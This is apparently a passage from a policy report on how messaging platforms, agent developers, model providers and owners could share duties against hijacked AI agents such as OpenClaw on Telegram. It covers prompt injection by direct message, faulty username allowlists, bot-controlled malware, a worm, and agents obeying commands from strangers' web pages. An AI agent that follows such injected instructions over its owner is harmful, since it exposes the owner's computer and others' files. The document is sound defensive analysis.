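| Show developers clearly which sender IDs are permanent | Strangers who pass as approved senders | Small changes to the bot API | Stealing an approved person's account | Platforms, and developers who must update their code |
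| Close new bots to strangers by default | Prompt injection by direct message; faulty allowlists | One more setting to build and explain | Stealing an account; getting the owner to forward text | Creators of public bots |
| Revoke malicious tokens quickly, with a published contact and response time | Malware that takes orders from a bot | Trained staff | A separate bot for each victim; a backup channel | Platforms, and owners of bots closed by mistake |
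| Notify the affected owner | Owners who keep using a compromised agent | Messages and user support | Using the attacker's own bot | Support staff, and owners who must clean their computers |
| Create a declared category for bots that control computers | Owners who miss warnings about flaws | Changes to every agent and platform | Leaving out the declaration | Honest owners and developers |
| Require identity checks that grow with a bot's power | Attackers who return under new names | Document checks and secure storage | Borrowed or stolen identities | Lawful creators, especially those who need anonymity |
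| Publish enforcement figures and allow appeals | Wrongful closures and neglected reports | Staff and record-keeping | Categories too broad to be informative | Platforms, particularly small ones |

### Duties that pass

The case is strongest for requiring platforms to close new bots to strangers. An attacker who wants to message a particular agent can't switch to another platform unless the owner has connected the agent to it, so the duty meets Kraakman's third condition unusually well. It would also have protected owners from OpenClaw's username failures, as long as the platform compared permanent IDs.

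Limiting new bots to their owners by default would be a small burden. Telegram already offers this restriction for managed bots, and someone who builds a public weather bot could open it to everyone with one setting. A law could exempt existing bots so that none suddenly stopped working. Owners should also be able to admit a few named people, because some would open their bots completely if they had to choose between "only me" and "everyone".

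The restriction wouldn't stop a thief who takes over an approved person's account, because a closed bot would still accept messages from that account. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police recorded 391 scams in which criminals used compromised WhatsApp accounts to approach the owners' contacts.

It also wouldn't help an agent that runs on a personal WhatsApp account, which has to receive messages from people its owner doesn't know. A new Singaporean code may offer some help. It requires messaging services to warn users about suspicious accounts and to offer filters for unknown contacts by January 31, 2027. AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026) lists WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat and iMessage among the seven services covered. The code is meant to protect people from scams, but a filter that blocks a stranger's message would also keep it from an agent on the same account.

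Marking permanent IDs clearly is a reasonable duty mainly because it takes so little work. The platforms had already documented these IDs when OpenClaw's developers compared usernames instead, so better labels alone might not achieve much. A platform could instead leave usernames out of the data it sends to a bot unless the developer requests them, which would make the same mistake harder to make.

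A permanent ID makes a person easier to track if every bot receives the same one. The platform could instead give each bot a different ID for that person, which would work just as well for an allowlist.

Platforms could reasonably be required to revoke bots quickly once someone has linked them to malware. Pastebin and Discord responded to Yao and colleagues within two days on average, so a two-day target for well-documented reports seems realistic for a large company. A law could also require the company to publish its actual response times.

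Acting quickly increases the risk of mistakes and of malicious reports. A platform could therefore suspend a bot and delete it only after a review, which would also preserve evidence.

A duty to notify owners is reasonable only if they are likely to see the notice. *Tell me you fixed it* (Cetin, Ganan and colleagues, 2019) describes disappointing clean-up rates after large-scale warnings about vulnerable systems, and the trial with Mirai suggests that an email may achieve nothing. Telegram could instead copy the trial's quarantine by suspending the owner's bot and showing a notice in the chat with instructions for checking the agent's settings. The suspension would last until the owner confirms that they have checked them. The owner would see the notice as soon as they tried to use the agent.

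Suspending a bot could leave an owner who is away from home unable to reach their computer, so platforms should require good evidence before doing it. If the attacker added their own bot, Telegram has no chat with the victim where it could show a warning. To reach the victim, it would have to give their IP address to someone who can identify the customer, such as the internet provider, and it would need a lawful way to share that data.

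Public reports and appeals don't stop attacks, so Kraakman's test fits them less well. They still pass because they limit the harm the other duties could do to innocent people. A useful report would give the number of bots closed for controlling computers, the typical response time, and the number of appeals made and won. In the EU, a right to appeal would also help owners of private bots, who may otherwise have to go to court.

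### Agent identifiers and declared categories

Researchers have proposed several ways to label AI agents so that others can tell who is responsible for them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, which could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. An "agent card" could hold further information, perhaps including whether the agent can run shell commands.

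*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft of the same model has its own identity. It describes IDs as most justified where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

A Telegram token already identifies a single bot, but only on Telegram. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that OAuth tokens similarly can't link an agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. An identifier shared across platforms could help an investigator establish that a suspicious Telegram bot and an employee's Slack app belong to the same copy of OpenClaw.

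An agent identifier would be less reliable during an attack. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that the deployer attach the identifier. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is in effect the deployer, so an attacker who controls their computer could remove the identifier or copy it to another machine. A hijacked agent could also carry a valid identifier.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software generates cryptographically, so that each is unique without a central provider. This would suit self-hosted agents and avoid letting one company control who gets an ID. But the paper also describes combining an agent's identities from different settings into a global view, which could help an investigator trace an attack but could equally expose an owner who keeps political work separate from their job.

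As of late 2025, it was too early to tell whether agent ID schemes would work at scale, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). IDs would be difficult to require on messaging platforms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that services used only by agents could require an ID, but that this would be harder for services that also deal with other software. Telegram, for example, would have to tell agents apart from millions of ordinary bots that have no ID.

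A declared category for bots that control computers would mainly help platforms warn honest owners about security flaws, since attackers wouldn't declare their bots. It is uncertain whether owners would act on the warnings, but a platform could test this with fairly little effort. OpenClaw could offer a voluntary declaration, and Telegram could send a security warning to a random half of the owners who made it. If many more of the warned owners than the unwarned ones installed the update that fixed the flaw, that would be some evidence for making the category compulsory.

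Any declaration that a bot has access to a computer should stay private. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users, and a public badge would make these bots easier for attackers to find.

### Identity checks and anonymity

Identity checks are reasonable when someone gains power over many people. Under another of Singapore's new codes, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must verify advertisers by January 31, 2027, or face fines of up to S$1 million, according to Chee (2026), in *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*. Telegram can count the bots a company manages, and checking the identity of a company that holds the tokens for thousands of customers' agents would be reasonable because its reach is comparable.

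Requiring platforms to check the identity of everyone who runs a private agent would not work. Telegram can't tell which bots are agents, so it would have to check the creator of every bot, including those that only report the weather. Determined criminals could still get around the check by using other people's identities. In 2024, Singapore's police seized more than 31,000 SIM cards in operations against SIM card misuse. Some retailers had registered extra cards in their customers' names, and criminals sold verification codes sent to registered numbers to people who wanted to activate messaging accounts.

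Dissidents have the strongest objection to identity checks. A database linking every bot to a passport might help trace a few of the state hackers who spy on them through Telegram, but hackers could register with false papers. If a government obtained the database, it could identify critics who run bots, putting their safety at risk.

Agents don't need legal names to recognise their owners. An allowlist only has to check that today's message comes from the same account as yesterday's, and a permanent numeric ID does this without revealing who the person is. The duties platforms could reasonably carry therefore leave anonymous owners largely unaffected, though owners must still give a phone number where the platform already requires one.

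### Small and volunteer-run services

A volunteer who runs a Matrix server for a club of 50 people can close an account, but probably can't promise to answer every report within two days. If a law required that response time under threat of a large fine, some volunteers would shut down their servers, and their users would move to platforms run by large companies.

Earlier rules avoided this problem by limiting whom they covered. Gmail's rules apply to senders of 5,000 or more messages a day, and Singapore's codes apply to services the government names. A law on chat bots could require guaranteed response times, detailed reports and formal appeals only from large platforms, and ask small ones only to publish a working contact address. The developers of the server software could build in permanent IDs and closed bots once for everyone who uses it.

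Attackers could move to the exempt services, as SLUB's operators did when they switched to their own Mattermost server. A legal duty wouldn't have helped in that case, because they ran the server themselves. Exempting honest volunteers would therefore give up little protection.

### Safety duties as pretexts

A duty to police others also gives a company power over them. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that a badly designed duty can create "unaccountable authority". A messaging company that sells its own assistant could use that authority to exclude rivals and say the law required it.

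A declared category would be especially easy to abuse, because it would give the company a list of its rivals' agents. The company could slow them all down, or charge them for a security review, when it launched its own agent.

A law could make it harder for platforms to use these duties as a pretext for closing competitors' bots. It could apply every duty equally to the platform's own agents, require the platform to give specific reasons for each closure, and let an outside body hear appeals. It could also state that connecting to a computer isn't by itself a reason to close a bot. A platform could still be slow to restore a competitor's bot, but publishing how long appeals take would make a pattern of delays easier to spot.

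### Should someone else be responsible?

Some of the burden could fall on the agent's developer, the model provider or the owner instead.

The case for placing duties on the developer is that one change to the software can protect every owner who installs it, whichever chat app they use. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped ClawWorm in tests, but owners have to turn it on themselves. Making the sandbox the default would probably do more against hijacking than any duty on Telegram. It would also protect against malicious web pages, which don't pass through Telegram.

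Zittrain predicted in 2006 that regulators would turn to software developers as control through intermediaries weakened. He worried that regulators might require developers to keep the power to recall or change programs already installed. For agents, that power would be dangerous, since anyone who stole it could reach every owner's computer. Open-source developers also can't stop people from removing a safeguard, and heavy liability might drive volunteers away. A duty to ship safe default settings and fix reported flaws is more reasonable than liability for everything an owner later changes.

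A model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI sees the orders and the proposed commands whichever messaging app carries them, so switching from Telegram to Discord doesn't hide them. It can also train its models to resist prompt injection and to ask before doing anything destructive. The tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal.

A model provider doesn't necessarily know who sent a command, and a stranger's request to delete a folder can look the same as the owner's. Monitoring would also expose private files to more scrutiny, and an attacker or owner could avoid it by switching to a model that runs locally. Providers could reasonably have a duty to test their models against prompt injection and publish the results, but making them responsible for every harmful command would require knowledge they don't have.

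The owner chooses to give the agent access to the computer, benefits from that access and can turn it off. Only the owner can say with confidence which orders were genuine, and someone has to clean the computer afterwards. If others always paid for the damage, owners would have less reason to use a sandbox. The quarantine trial gives some support to making owners partly responsible, since most customers removed an infection they barely understood once the provider had got their attention.

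But owners can't protect themselves from a flaw that nobody has told them about, and the accountant's clients had no say in whether an agent could open their files. It is fair to hold owners responsible for their settings and for acting on a clear warning, but others have to supply the safe defaults and the warning.

A messaging platform can disconnect every computer that shares a malicious bot token without waiting for a developer's update or finding the victims. No one else can do this as quickly, and large platforms can afford the staff. The case for platform responsibility is therefore strong when malware uses its own bot. It is much weaker when a hijacked agent follows instructions on a stranger's web page, because the developer and the model provider can intervene before the command runs, and the messaging platform may have carried none of the traffic.
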